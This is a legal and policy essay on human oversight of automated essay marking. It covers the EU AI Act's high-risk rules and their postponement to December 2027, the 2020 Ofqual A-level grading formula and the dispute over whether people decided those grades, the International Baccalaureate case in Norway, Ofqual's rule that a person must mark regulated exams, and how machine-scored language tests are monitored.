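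Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. They must document the intended purpose, the condition they rely on and why the system does no profiling, and then register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A school can look up the database entry before buying a system, but the entry records only the provider's own conclusion.

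### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is behaving unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking;
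- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For marking software, the stop button probably matters least, since a school can usually delay the release of grades. The output can be hard to interpret. Suppose the software gives the same essay marks ranging from 56 to 61 over several runs. A teacher who sees only "58" cannot interpret the mark properly, because some runs put the student over the boundary of 60. The software should show the range, or at least warn that the essay is close to a boundary.

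Article 15 also requires the provider to include accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A single average would not help much when a teacher receives an essay written as an imaginary interrogation of a diplomat, because the teacher needs to know how the software performs on essays with an unusual form.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning on the login page might be enough to comply. Such a warning would probably do little for a teacher confirming marks for 150 essays. A provider could instead hide the proposed mark until the teacher has entered one, or display the passages that count most strongly against the proposed mark. The Act does not specifically require either feature, but it does require oversight measures to match the risks and the context of use.

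The provider's duties beyond Article 14 include managing risks, checking the quality of the training data, keeping technical documentation and making the system record its own operation. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. Providers of grading software can do this assessment themselves, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that involves an outside assessment body.

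### What the school must do, and what the student may ask

A school that uses the software is a deployer under the Act. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements overlap with the criteria for meaningful involvement under data protection law, but they do not mention time. A teacher with 36 seconds for each essay could be competent, trained and authorised to change the mark, so "support" will have to include enough time to do the work.

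The school must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. State schools may also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use the system, because public authorities must do so for high-risk systems, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

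Article 86 gives the student a right to a clear explanation from the school of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system and had a legal or similarly significant effect that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

To get an explanation under Article 86, the student does not have to show that the decision was solely automated. Suppose the teacher reads the essay, agrees with the software and records 58. The GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions probably does not apply, since a person decided. Under Article 86, the student could still learn that the software had proposed 58 before the teacher read the essay, and that both the software and the teacher marked it down for the missing conclusion. Article 86 applies only where EU law does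 not already provide the same right.

The right to an explanation does not give the student a new mark or a human review. It also requires a significant effect, so it is still unclear whether coursework qualifies. Software that marks a minor essay may be high-risk for the whole class, but only the few students whose final grade depends on the essay can demand an explanation.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

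The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. For systems listed in Annex III, including grading software, the classification rules and the duties in Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500 notes that the new date is fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

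Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It is unlikely to be of much use yet, because the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The high-risk rules apply to marking software that a provider puts on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, this depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a school could buy a new copy in 2029 and still be outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline would presumably protect students at many state schools, but a private school might use an unchanged product indefinitely.

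This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which is unfortunate when the software could be improved. Many products built on language models change whenever the underlying model does. For much marking software, the length of the reprieve will depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design.

### Burden and "effective" oversight

The most obvious objection to the Act is the cost of complying with it. Documentation and risk management weigh more heavily on a start-up with one essay-marking product than on a large testing company, which can spread the work over millions of scripts. The European Union partly accepted this criticism when it postponed the rules, conceding that compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards and national authorities were late.

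The Omnibus also reduced some of the work. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees, can use simplified technical documentation and a quality management system scaled to their size. Their fines are capped at the lower of the two possible maximum amounts. Most of this helps the companies that make the software, while a small school still has to find a competent overseer among its own staff.

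The cost is a good reason to make compliance simpler, but a weaker reason to remove grading from Annex III, because a developer's size has no bearing on how much a wrong grade harms a student. A more practical worry is that the rules will push schools away from purpose-built marking tools, which come with instructions and accuracy figures, and towards general chatbots that teachers use informally. That would leave students with less protection and be hard for a regulator to detect.

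The other objection is that nobody can say exactly what "effective" oversight means. Article 14 lists abilities that overseers must have, but it sets no minimum for how many of the software's errors they must catch. A teacher who corrects six wrong marks in ten and a teacher who corrects one in ten might both have all the listed abilities.

A law that applies to exams, border control and power grids has to be somewhat vague. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and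 26.

A workable test for marking would be fairly simple. A provider could put 40 deliberately wrong marks among 400 proposed marks, ask teachers to review them under normal time pressure, and publish how many wrong marks the teachers corrected and how many correct marks they changed to wrong ones. If the standards require only an override button and a training course, a school could meet them without knowing whether its teachers catch wrong marks.

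## The 2020 exam grades calculated by formula

The best-known dispute over whether people or a machine decided students' grades followed the British government's decision in March 2020 to cancel that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students still needed results, especially for A levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to arrange for calculated grades. Greater Manchester Combined Authority's *GMCA letter to Ofqual, 17 August 2020* (2020) quotes the direction. The minister asked for results based on schools' judgements of their students and for a national spread of grades similar to that of earlier years, two aims that turned out to conflict.

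Schools sent the exam boards a rank order of the students in each subject and a grade for each student, meant to be the one the student would most likely have got. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on results day, estimates that awarding these grades unchanged would have raised the share of A*s, the top A-level grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one student, but it makes grades too high overall because some students have a bad day every year.

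Ofqual also cited research suggesting that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. For most classes, it therefore kept the teachers' rankings but replaced their predicted grades with grades calculated by a formula.

### From past results to this year's grades

For one grade in one subject at one school, the formula is

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

where

- *P* is the predicted share of this year's students who get that grade or a higher one;
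- *c* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or higher (for most A levels, the students of 2017 to 2019);
- *q* is the share of this year's students who would get it if they did as well as students across the country with similar earlier results;
- *p* is the same expected share for the school's past students;
- *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier results are on record, either this year or in the past data, whichever is lower.

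For A levels, the earlier results were GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. Ofqual divided students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE score. In its example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 9.2% of the next band. Adding up these chances across a class gives the expected number of A*s. The difference *q* − *p* shows whether this year's class is stronger or weaker than earlier classes. A student's own GCSEs affected the prediction for the class but did not determine that student's grade.

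Suppose 10% of a school's history students got an A* in past years, and the adjustment adds 5 percentage points. *P* is then 15%, so a class of 20 gets three A*s, which go to the three students the teacher ranked highest. The fourth-ranked student gets an A at best, even if the teacher proposed an A* for six students and that student is better than anyone the school taught in the previous three years.

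In a final step, the exam boards adjusted the results nationally. They gave each student a notional mark based on rank and the school's prediction, then set cut-offs so that the totals for each subject roughly matched the predictions. This could move a student near a boundary up or down a grade, again without anyone considering the student's work.

The formula also disadvantaged schools that were improving. Ofqual had decided not to account for trends in a school's results, so if a school's share of A*s had risen steadily from 5% to 15% over three years, the formula started from about 10%. If a school had no A*s in the past data and its intake was similar to earlier years, the formula predicted none.

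The formula could fail students whose teachers expected them to pass. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of a school's 89 past students had failed, and the student ranked last in a class of 35 gets a fail. Nationally, teachers had predicted fails for about 0.3% of A-level entries, or roughly 2,200, while the calculated results contained about 12,900. This was still a smaller share than in 2019, when 2.5% of entries failed. But teachers had predicted passes for at least 10,000 of the entries that the formula failed, and nobody had seen any new work that suggested otherwise.

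### Small classes

Past results say little about a class of four, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades when numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either of two numbers is low:

*H* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*n* + 0.5/*m*)

Here *n* is the number of students this year and *m* is the total number in the past data. If *H* was below 5, or the school had no past data, students got their teachers' grades. If *H* was above 15, those grades had no weight. In between, their weight was (15 − *H*) ÷ 10.

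Lawyers and campaigners often described the limits as class sizes of 5 and 15. But *m* usually adds up three years, so for a subject with the same number of students every year, the limits came sooner:

| Students each year | *H* | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 60% |
| 8 | 12 | 30% |
| 10 | 15 | None |

Teachers' grades were generally optimistic, so using them helped students in small classes. In 72% of schools and colleges offering Latin, the class was small enough to get teachers' grades outright, compared with 8% for psychology. Among the students Ofqual could match to earlier results, the share of A grades or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.5 points above it in psychology.

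The same student could benefit in one subject and lose out in another. Leigh Day's *Law firm threatening legal action over A-level grades* (2020) gives the example of a student with predicted As in maths and further maths. The maths class is large, so the model takes the school's past results into account and lowers the grade to a B. The further maths class is small, so the student keeps the A.

Ofqual had foreseen the problem. It could have offset the generosity by grading larger classes more harshly, but it decided that this would be worse for those students than letting national results rise. The choice is defensible, though it left students in large classes competing for university places with students who had kept their teachers' grades.

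At independent schools, which tend to have smaller classes, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points, from 43.9% to 48.6%. At comprehensives it rose by 2.0 points, from 19.8% to 21.8%. Both types of school gained about a tenth relative to their starting share, though critics stressed the gap in points. At colleges that teach mostly 16- to 18-year-olds, often in large classes, the share rose by only 0.3 points, from 20.5% to 20.8%.

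It is less clear that the model treated poorer students worse overall. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at A and A*, but larger for poorer students at lower grades. Ofqual concluded from its wider analysis that the process had introduced no bias. However, an average for a social group can look fair while the formula misjudges many people within it, such as strong students at schools with weak past results.

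### Lowered grades and the withdrawal

Exam boards released the A-level results on 13 August. About 281,000 of the 718,276 grades (39.1%) were lower than the teachers' grades. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.5% of all grades were lower by two or more. Only 2.2% were higher.

A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Results were slightly better than in 2019, with 27.6% of grades at A or above. Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 exams and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure leaves out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject and the test assumed that schools' rank orders were correct. An error of one grade could also make a student miss a university offer.

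Over 250,000 people signed a petition in response, according to Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from west London who was pleased with his own results, started the petition, and Foxglove, a campaign group, supported his legal challenge. On 15 August Ofqual published a policy on using mock exam results in appeals. Within hours, it said that its board was reviewing the policy (*Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020*, 2020).

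The government reversed its policy on 17 August. Students would get the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020). The change also covered GCSEs, whose results came out three days later. Based on the technical report's figures, at least 37.7% of A-level grades would now be A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019.

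This did not remove the model entirely. The 2.2% of A-level grades that it had raised, roughly 16,000, stayed at the calculated level.

### Whether people had decided the grades

Article 22 of the GDPR, which then applied in the UK, restricts "solely" automated decisions that significantly affect people. The grades determined university places, so the dispute was mainly about whether people had taken a meaningful part in deciding them. Ofqual (2020) argued in its privacy impact statement that people had done so both before and after the calculation. Teachers supplied grades and a rank order, and the model did not change the rank order. Officers at the exam boards then reviewed the results and could refuse to sign them off. Ofqual also said that the model used no artificial intelligence, but this is irrelevant because Article 22 covers any kind of automated processing.

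The day before results came out, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) said that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, "either wholly, or in combination with the statistics". But a Foxglove press release, reproduced in Statewatch's *UK* (2020), quoted Ofqual as saying that in subjects with more than 15 entries at a school, teachers' predicted grades "will not be used". Both statements can be true, because a teacher's ranking of students is also a judgement.

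Teachers did more than enter data. They considered each student, and their ranking determined which of two classmates got the better grade. But they could not change how many good grades the class received. A teacher who thought the fourth-ranked student deserved an A* could get them one only by moving them above a classmate, who would then lose the A*. Teachers also had to submit the ranks before they knew where the grade cut-offs would fall.

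Human judgement comes before a formula in a normal year too, which seems the best argument Ofqual could make, but the judgement is of a different kind. An examiner judges how good a student's work is when marking the script. The exam board then sets a boundary, with the help of statistics, that applies to everyone who took the exam, and a computer turns the mark into a grade. In 2020, the teachers' ranks showed only who was better than whom at one school. Teachers also submitted grades based on how good they thought each student was, but the formula ignored those grades in larger classes.

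Human input before a formula can be enough if it settles the question being decided and the formula only converts the answer. The teachers' ranking of students did not settle what grade each student should get.

The exam boards' sign-off came at a better time, when a person could still have corrected the formula's mistakes. According to Ofqual, staff checked the results for each subject, looked at individual schools "where appropriate" and investigated anomalies. But Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020) stated that the boards "must follow the process" it laid down, so the officers may have had little freedom to depart from it. They also had no students' work to look at, so an officer might have noticed that a whole college's results looked wrong, but could hardly have known that its fourth-ranked history student deserved an A*.

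That is supervision of a system and does not amount to considering each case. On these facts, the calculated grades in larger classes look solely automated, while the teachers' grades in the smallest classes clearly do not. A court could have disagreed, because there was little case law in 2020. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, which treated a score as a decision when others draw strongly on it, came three years later.

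Lawyers at the time were cautious about whether Article 22 applied. A commentary published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, said the results were, on the face of it, exactly what the article was designed for, but that it was debatable whether the decisions were "solely" automated because teachers had provided input. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons suggested that human involvement through appeals might also matter.

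The appeals were too narrow to add much human judgement. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, only a school or college could appeal, and the main grounds were that the exam board had used the wrong data, failed to follow the procedure or issued the wrong result. On those grounds, an official could check that the formula had run properly without asking whether the result was fair to the student. Ofqual later added a route for exceptional cases, such as a major change at a school. The minister's direction had limited appeals so that they would not overturn teachers' professional judgement, but the formula had already overturned it for one student in a separate challenge, described by Landmark Chambers, whose grades fell from three Bs to three Es.

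His lawyers proposed either an appeal on the merits for every student with a lowered grade, or a rule that no result could fall by more than one grade. Appeals would have added real human judgement after the formula, but they would have been difficult to run. About 281,000 A-level grades had been lowered, and without exam scripts, reviewers would have had to rely on classwork, mock exams and the same teachers' opinions. They might well have restored much of the teachers' optimism that the formula was meant to remove. A cap would have been much quicker, but it would have applied another formula instead of human judgement.

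### Why no court ruled

In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) restated the limits on solely automated decisions and the general duty of fairness. It reported Ofqual's view that no automated decision-making took place, without endorsing or rejecting it. It told students to complain to their exam board first.

*A-levels and data protection* (2020), a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, says this conflicts with Ofqual's privacy statement, which refers to "automated elements as well as human elements". The two statements are compatible if the ICO meant solely automated decisions, though its wording was careless. The post's stronger objection is that the GDPR obliges the ICO to handle complaints, and nothing in the relevant article says that people must first take them elsewhere.

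After the withdrawal, the ICO told GRC World Forums that it was still looking into the matter. Its later *Decision notice* (2021) concerned a freedom of information request for statistics on the adjusted grades, not Article 22. The ICO found that the public interest favoured disclosure.

At least three challengers sent Ofqual the formal letter that comes before a court claim:

- Parfitt-Ford's lawyers argued that the model exceeded Ofqual's powers, produced irrational results and broke data protection rules, including those on profiling and automated decisions, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020).
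- The Good Law Project, a campaign group, and several students with grades at least two below their teachers' objected mainly to the lack of an appeal on the merits.
- Greater Manchester's combined authority argued that Ofqual had ignored its statutory objectives and the minister's direction, and that the model indirectly discriminated against students at large colleges.

Only Parfitt-Ford's letter clearly raised automated decision-making, as one ground among several. A court could have found the model unlawful on other grounds without ruling on whether teachers had decided the grades. The government withdrew the calculated grades less than 24 hours before his lawyers were due to file the claim, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020). Students then received the higher of the two grades, which left little to sue over.

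### The International Baccalaureate in Norway

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which also based its 2020 grades partly on past results, faced a regulator more willing to intervene. The IB insisted that its model was not an algorithm and declined to publish it, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, asked the IB for details of how it processed students' results.

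Datatilsynet then issued a draft decision, on 8 August 2020 according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. Datatilsynet intended to order the IB to rectify grades based on "school context" and "historical data", and gave the IB until 21 August to object.

The right to rectification lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. It applies whether or not a human helped produce the data, so a regulator that uses it doesn't have to decide how much the teachers contributed. The argument that the grades were inaccurate has some force, because earlier students' results are weak evidence of what a current student knows. But the correct grade is hard to determine when the student never sat the exam, and removing the school's history from the calculation would still leave an estimate.

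The IB adjusted its results on 17 August, the same day as the British government's reversal, and promised that no student would get a lower grade than before. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) suggested this may have been a response to the Norwegian investigation. At the end of August, Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) said that the adjustment had answered the concerns "at least in part" and that the case might fall to the British regulator. It is unclear whether Datatilsynet ever made its order final.

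## Who may mark an exam

UK data protection law now lets organisations set most grades by software alone, as long as they explain the result and offer a human review. Exam boards in England still may not do this, because separate rules from Ofqual, the regulator whose formula produced the 2020 grades, require a person to mark GCSEs, A levels and the other qualifications it oversees.

### Ofqual's definition of an assessor

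The requirement rests on how Ofqual defines an assessor. *Section J*, the glossary of its rulebook, describes one as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using set criteria to judge what level a student has reached. According to Tes, Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using software as the sole marker does not comply. Ofqual (2026) repeated this in January, citing the lack of human judgement and the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. Ofqual updated its policy paper on AI in July and said that its approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

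The definition has no threshold like the "significant effect" in data protection law, and no exception for students who consent. It includes the review of marking, so software could not decide an appeal alone either. The rule also applies when schools and colleges do the marking themselves, according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from Gateway Qualifications, an organisation that awards qualifications. The rule doesn't cover essays that don't count towards a regulated qualification, so a teacher can still let software mark practice work.

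An exam board probably could not successfully argue that it is the assessor and the software is only its tool. The same glossary says that "person" can include a company unless the context suggests otherwise, but its definition of an assessor also describes making judgements, and Ofqual insists that the judgement be human.

It is less clear how much of the marking a person must do. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson mostly refers to AI as the "sole" marker, but at one point says that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the rules. The difference matters when an examiner checks the software's mark. If the software gives an essay 58 and an examiner sees that mark, reads the essay and agrees, the software is not the sole marker but might still be the primary one. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement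 needed for accountability a key regulatory question, but does not answer it.

### Where the judgement happens

Computers have marked multiple-choice tests for decades, and Ofqual does not object. It classes computer marking that uses clear marking matrices as a "non-AI technical system" (Ofqual, 2024). Williamson's account of mark schemes helps to explain why such marking seems acceptable but machine marking of essays does not.

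- An objective scheme gives one correct answer, and the marker checks whether the student's answer matches it.
- A points-based scheme lists things that earn credit, and the marker looks for them.
- A levels-based scheme describes several levels of performance. The marker decides which description fits best and then picks an exact mark within that level.

Experts make nearly all the judgements in an objective scheme when they write the question and the answer key, whereas much of the judgement in a levels-based scheme happens when someone reads the work. For example, an essay on the causes of the First World War written as an imaginary interrogation of a diplomat might fit the top level for evidence and a lower one for structure, and nobody can decide those levels before the student has written it.

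Williamson holds that no current AI system exercises academic judgement. On this view, judging means deliberating about what another mind has produced, whereas software does something closer to calculation, though it may reach the same mark as an examiner.

This is a claim about what marking software is, so better marks alone cannot refute it. But the claim can justify only so much, because a student who gets the right mark from a calculation may reasonably ask what they have lost. Williamson accepts that the established methods for testing automated marking don't require human-like understanding, and that there is a principled case for using machine marks in important exams under the right conditions. The case against automated marking therefore has to rest mainly on the practical objections.

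### Accuracy and explanation

Exams in England are unusually awkward to mark with software because exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never test them on students first. A board therefore cannot know in advance how well a system will mark this summer's history question. Good results on last year's question are weak evidence, because performance can vary from one question to another. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend checking short-answer marking software on each new exam. That requires people to mark a batch of the new scripts, which uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

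Most candidates also write by hand, so software would first have to transcribe their scripts. Transcription tools that use language models can replace an unlikely word with a more common one without flagging the change. This could correct a candidate's misspelling, or remove an unusual but accurate term, before marking begins.

A language model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, and the provider may change the model without notice. Much of the evidence Williamson reviews comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, so this part of the case is likely to become outdated first. The lack of testing on new questions is a longer-lasting problem because it comes from how the exams work.

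Even close agreement with examiners would not be enough to show that the software marks well. Suppose longer history essays tend to be better, and the software gives most of its credit for length. Its marks will agree with the examiners' fairly well until students find out and start padding their essays. Williamson therefore wants evidence that the marks depend on the qualities the exam is supposed to test.

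That evidence is hard to get from a system whose workings even its designers cannot follow. Ofqual's rules require a board to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work. Williamson points out that, without further investigation, nobody could rule out that the software had based its mark on only the first half of an essay. Scoring the essay again without its second half would show whether that half affected the mark, but not whether the software had given it the right weight.

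Human examiners cannot fully explain their marks either. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that AI should be compared with institutions rather than individual minds, because institutions make important decisions using procedures that compensate for individual weaknesses. Exam boards, for example, train their markers, align their marking with a principal examiner's, and monitor the marks they give.

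Maclure's reply works well against letting software mark without those procedures, but less well against a board that puts the software through them, with trial scripts, a principal examiner and statistical checks. Some of the procedures would need changing, because an examiner who marks too harshly can discuss a script with a senior colleague, while a model can only be adjusted and retested. But the reply gives no reason to think that an institution could never compensate for a machine's weaknesses as it does for a person's.

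### Random errors, bias and the social contract

Williamson, citing the assessment researcher Paul Newton, writes that the public tends to tolerate random error in marking more than bias. Newton's explanation is that exams exist partly to replace bribery and nepotism as ways of distributing opportunities, so an error that looks like favouritism undermines that purpose in a way that bad luck does not.

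Errors that all go in the same direction distort a student's average more than random errors of the same size. Suppose a student's result is the average of ten essays, and each mark is wrong by three points. If each error is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, many of them cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about one point (3 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.95). If the software takes three points off every essay because of some feature of the student's English, the average is wrong by the full three points.

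A fault in one grading system could affect every candidate with the same style of writing, whereas a biased human examiner affects only the scripts that examiner marks. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. He worries that a model's opacity could hide such a problem.

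Bauckham and Williamson both describe qualifications as a social contract. Students take a standardised exam on the promise that employers and universities will value the result, and the result keeps its value only while people trust it. Students currently expect trained examiners to mark their work. Bauckham concludes that even a technically perfect system would fail if people did not understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes.

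The 2020 results showed how quickly confidence can collapse, although the formula used that year, unlike marking software, did not assess students' work. Williamson notes that legitimate expectations come from promises and established practice, both of which can change. If a board announced two years before a course began that software would mark the exam, students who chose the course could hardly say the board had broken a promise. The social contract is therefore a good reason to require long notice and public agreement, but a weak one for a permanent ban.

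Williamson also describes a loss that students would not notice at first. Many examiners are practising teachers, who use what they learn from marking in their teaching. If software replaced most of them, schools would lose some of that expertise, and fewer people could take over if the software failed in July. Software trained on one year's marks might also keep applying that year's idea of a good history essay after historians and teachers had changed theirs.

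### Appeals against a machine's mark

Bauckham's most distinctive objection concerns students' challenges to their results. In evidence to MPs on 13 January 2026, published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), he called it a principle of natural justice that a student who thinks a grade is wrong can ask "a different human being" to look at the work. He then asked what would follow if that person disagreed with the software, since the same algorithms would have marked all the other candidates, including those who had not asked for a review.

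Suppose the software has marked 20,000 history scripts. One student appeals a mark of 58, and an examiner gives the essay 62. The gap might be ordinary variation between markers, or the software might undervalue essays written as dialogues. If it does, every other student who wrote a dialogue may also have too low a mark.

The board's next step should depend on whether it can explain the error. If it can, Williamson suggests, people could re-mark only the affected scripts, although those students would then in practice face slightly different criteria from everyone else. If it can't, the board may have to consider having people re-mark all 20,000, after the results have come out and while universities are filling their places.

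Bauckham worries that one correction could oblige the board to repair everything at once, nearly the reverse of Huq's fear that correcting individual cases would delay the repair of a faulty system. The difficulty is real, but it partly counts in favour of machine marking. When a human examiner undervalues dialogues, the fault may affect a few hundred scripts and never come to light, because nobody compares them. For students who never appealed, an error that obliges the board to re-mark everyone's scripts is better than one nobody finds, provided the board does the re-marking.

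### Uses that Ofqual accepts

Ofqual supports using AI to check marks and train markers, but has shown little sign of going further. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) previewed a July 2026 speech in which Bauckham was due to say that AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in the exam system. He was also due to say that AI was not as good at marking as people might think and that "we must remain in charge".

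Williamson compares several ways of combining software with examiners, most of them hypothetical under the current rules:

| Arrangement | Main points Williamson raises |
|---|---|
| AI marks and a person checks a sample | The board has a heavy burden of proof, and one bad mark may put all the others in doubt |
| AI marks and a person reviews every script | It saves no work, and the reviewer may accept marks uncritically |
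| AI and a person mark separately, and a large gap triggers a review | The examiner's mark is independent, and the board gets an extra check on its markers |
| AI marks most scripts and a person marks those the system flags | Students may face slightly different criteria |
| AI marks some qualities of the work and a person marks others | The same strength may earn credit twice |

The third arrangement is closest to the quality assurance that Ofqual welcomes, and it could improve on current practice. Boards do not have the time or money to mark every script twice, so a second examiner usually sees a script only if the board selects it for a check or someone queries the result. Software could mark every script a second time. If an examiner gave an essay 45 and the software gave it 58, a senior examiner could review the essay before the results came out.

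The check misses cases where the examiner and the software make the same mistake, because their marks agree. It can also lead to unequal treatment. If the software's marks often differ from examiners' marks for students who learned English recently, those students' work will go to review more often, and Williamson recommends monitoring for this. Still, a person has marked every script, and the student can appeal to another person.

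### Academic judgement in universities

In the UK, outsiders generally may not overrule a university's academic judgement, which gives universities a different reason to keep people involved in marking. *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Jim Dickinson, Wonkhe, October 2026) explains the rule. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The courts have similarly declined to say what mark or class of degree a student deserves.

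The protection covers only matters on which, in the OIA's words, "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so a decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can examine the facts of a case and whether the procedure was fair.

Suppose the 58 is for a university essay. If the student complains that the examiner failed to appreciate the dialogue form, the university can reply that this is academic judgement, and the complaint will probably go no further. A complaint that no examiner read the essay, however, raises a question of fact. Dickinson argues that a university that lets software do the marking could lose the protection of academic judgement, because students can dispute whether an expert formed a view at all.

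Bauckham thinks a person must mark an exam partly so that the student can challenge the mark in front of another person. But in a university, the student can't challenge an essay mark outside the university because a person judged the essay. Universities therefore have a self-interested reason to keep academics marking, which may prove more reliable than concern for students' dignity.

Dickinson doubts that having an academic approve the software's marks would solve the problem, because people tend to keep a number they have been shown. He adds that there are savings only if the academic does not really redo the thinking, and in that case the mark is no longer the academic's judgement.

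Software could save time on typing comments, adding up marks or finding the passage where a student discusses the alliance system, and still leave all the evaluating to the academic. An academic might also read a good essay carefully, agree with the proposed mark and finish sooner than they would have without it. But a university that expects marking time to fall by three-quarters would struggle to show that its academics were still forming their own views.

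Nobody seems to have tested the argument yet. In the closest case Dickinson cites, which the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detection tool. A marker who had openly used software would have to give a different account, perhaps with notes showing which parts of the evaluation were their own.

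Without the protection, the OIA would more likely ask whether the university had followed a fair procedure than start marking essays itself. It might recommend that an academic mark the work properly, and the student might then get 58 again.

Dickinson mentions that students tend to be vehemently opposed when surveys ask whether academics should use AI in marking. He gives these answers little weight because the questions rarely specify the kind of marking, whether a person takes part, or what the university would do with the money saved. A student might object to software that decides their mark but welcome software that detects when an examiner has missed the last page.

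### Language tests that machines score

Williamson describes automated essay scoring as well established in two important tests: TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study.

These tests suit automated marking better than a history A level does. Essays in automated scoring research are typically about 300 words long, and their scores usually reflect the quality of the writing more than its content. Language tests also repeatedly assess the same skill in similar candidates, so an organisation can spend heavily on testing its software and use the results for years. An exam board that writes a new question about the First World War every summer would have to repeat much of that work.

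When no examiner judges the individual essay, human judgement has to enter through the way the system is built or instructed. In older scoring engines, experts choose the features that count, such as the range of vocabulary, and train the system on essays that people have marked. A person with the right training can then follow how the features produce a score. Newer systems may learn their own features from the marked essays, and nobody can readily interpret those features. If an organisation gives a general language model a mark scheme and asks for a score, human judgement enters only through the mark scheme, the instructions and any sample answers.

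The organisation can then monitor the overall results. Williamson cites the technical manual of the Duolingo English Test as an example of experts monitoring the statistics of machine-scored questions. If scores on one writing task suddenly fell while scores on the others held steady, for instance, the experts would investigate. They could find a fault affecting thousands of people, but they would be very unlikely to discover that one unusual essay deserved a higher score. Williamson leaves open whether such monitoring should count as human review.

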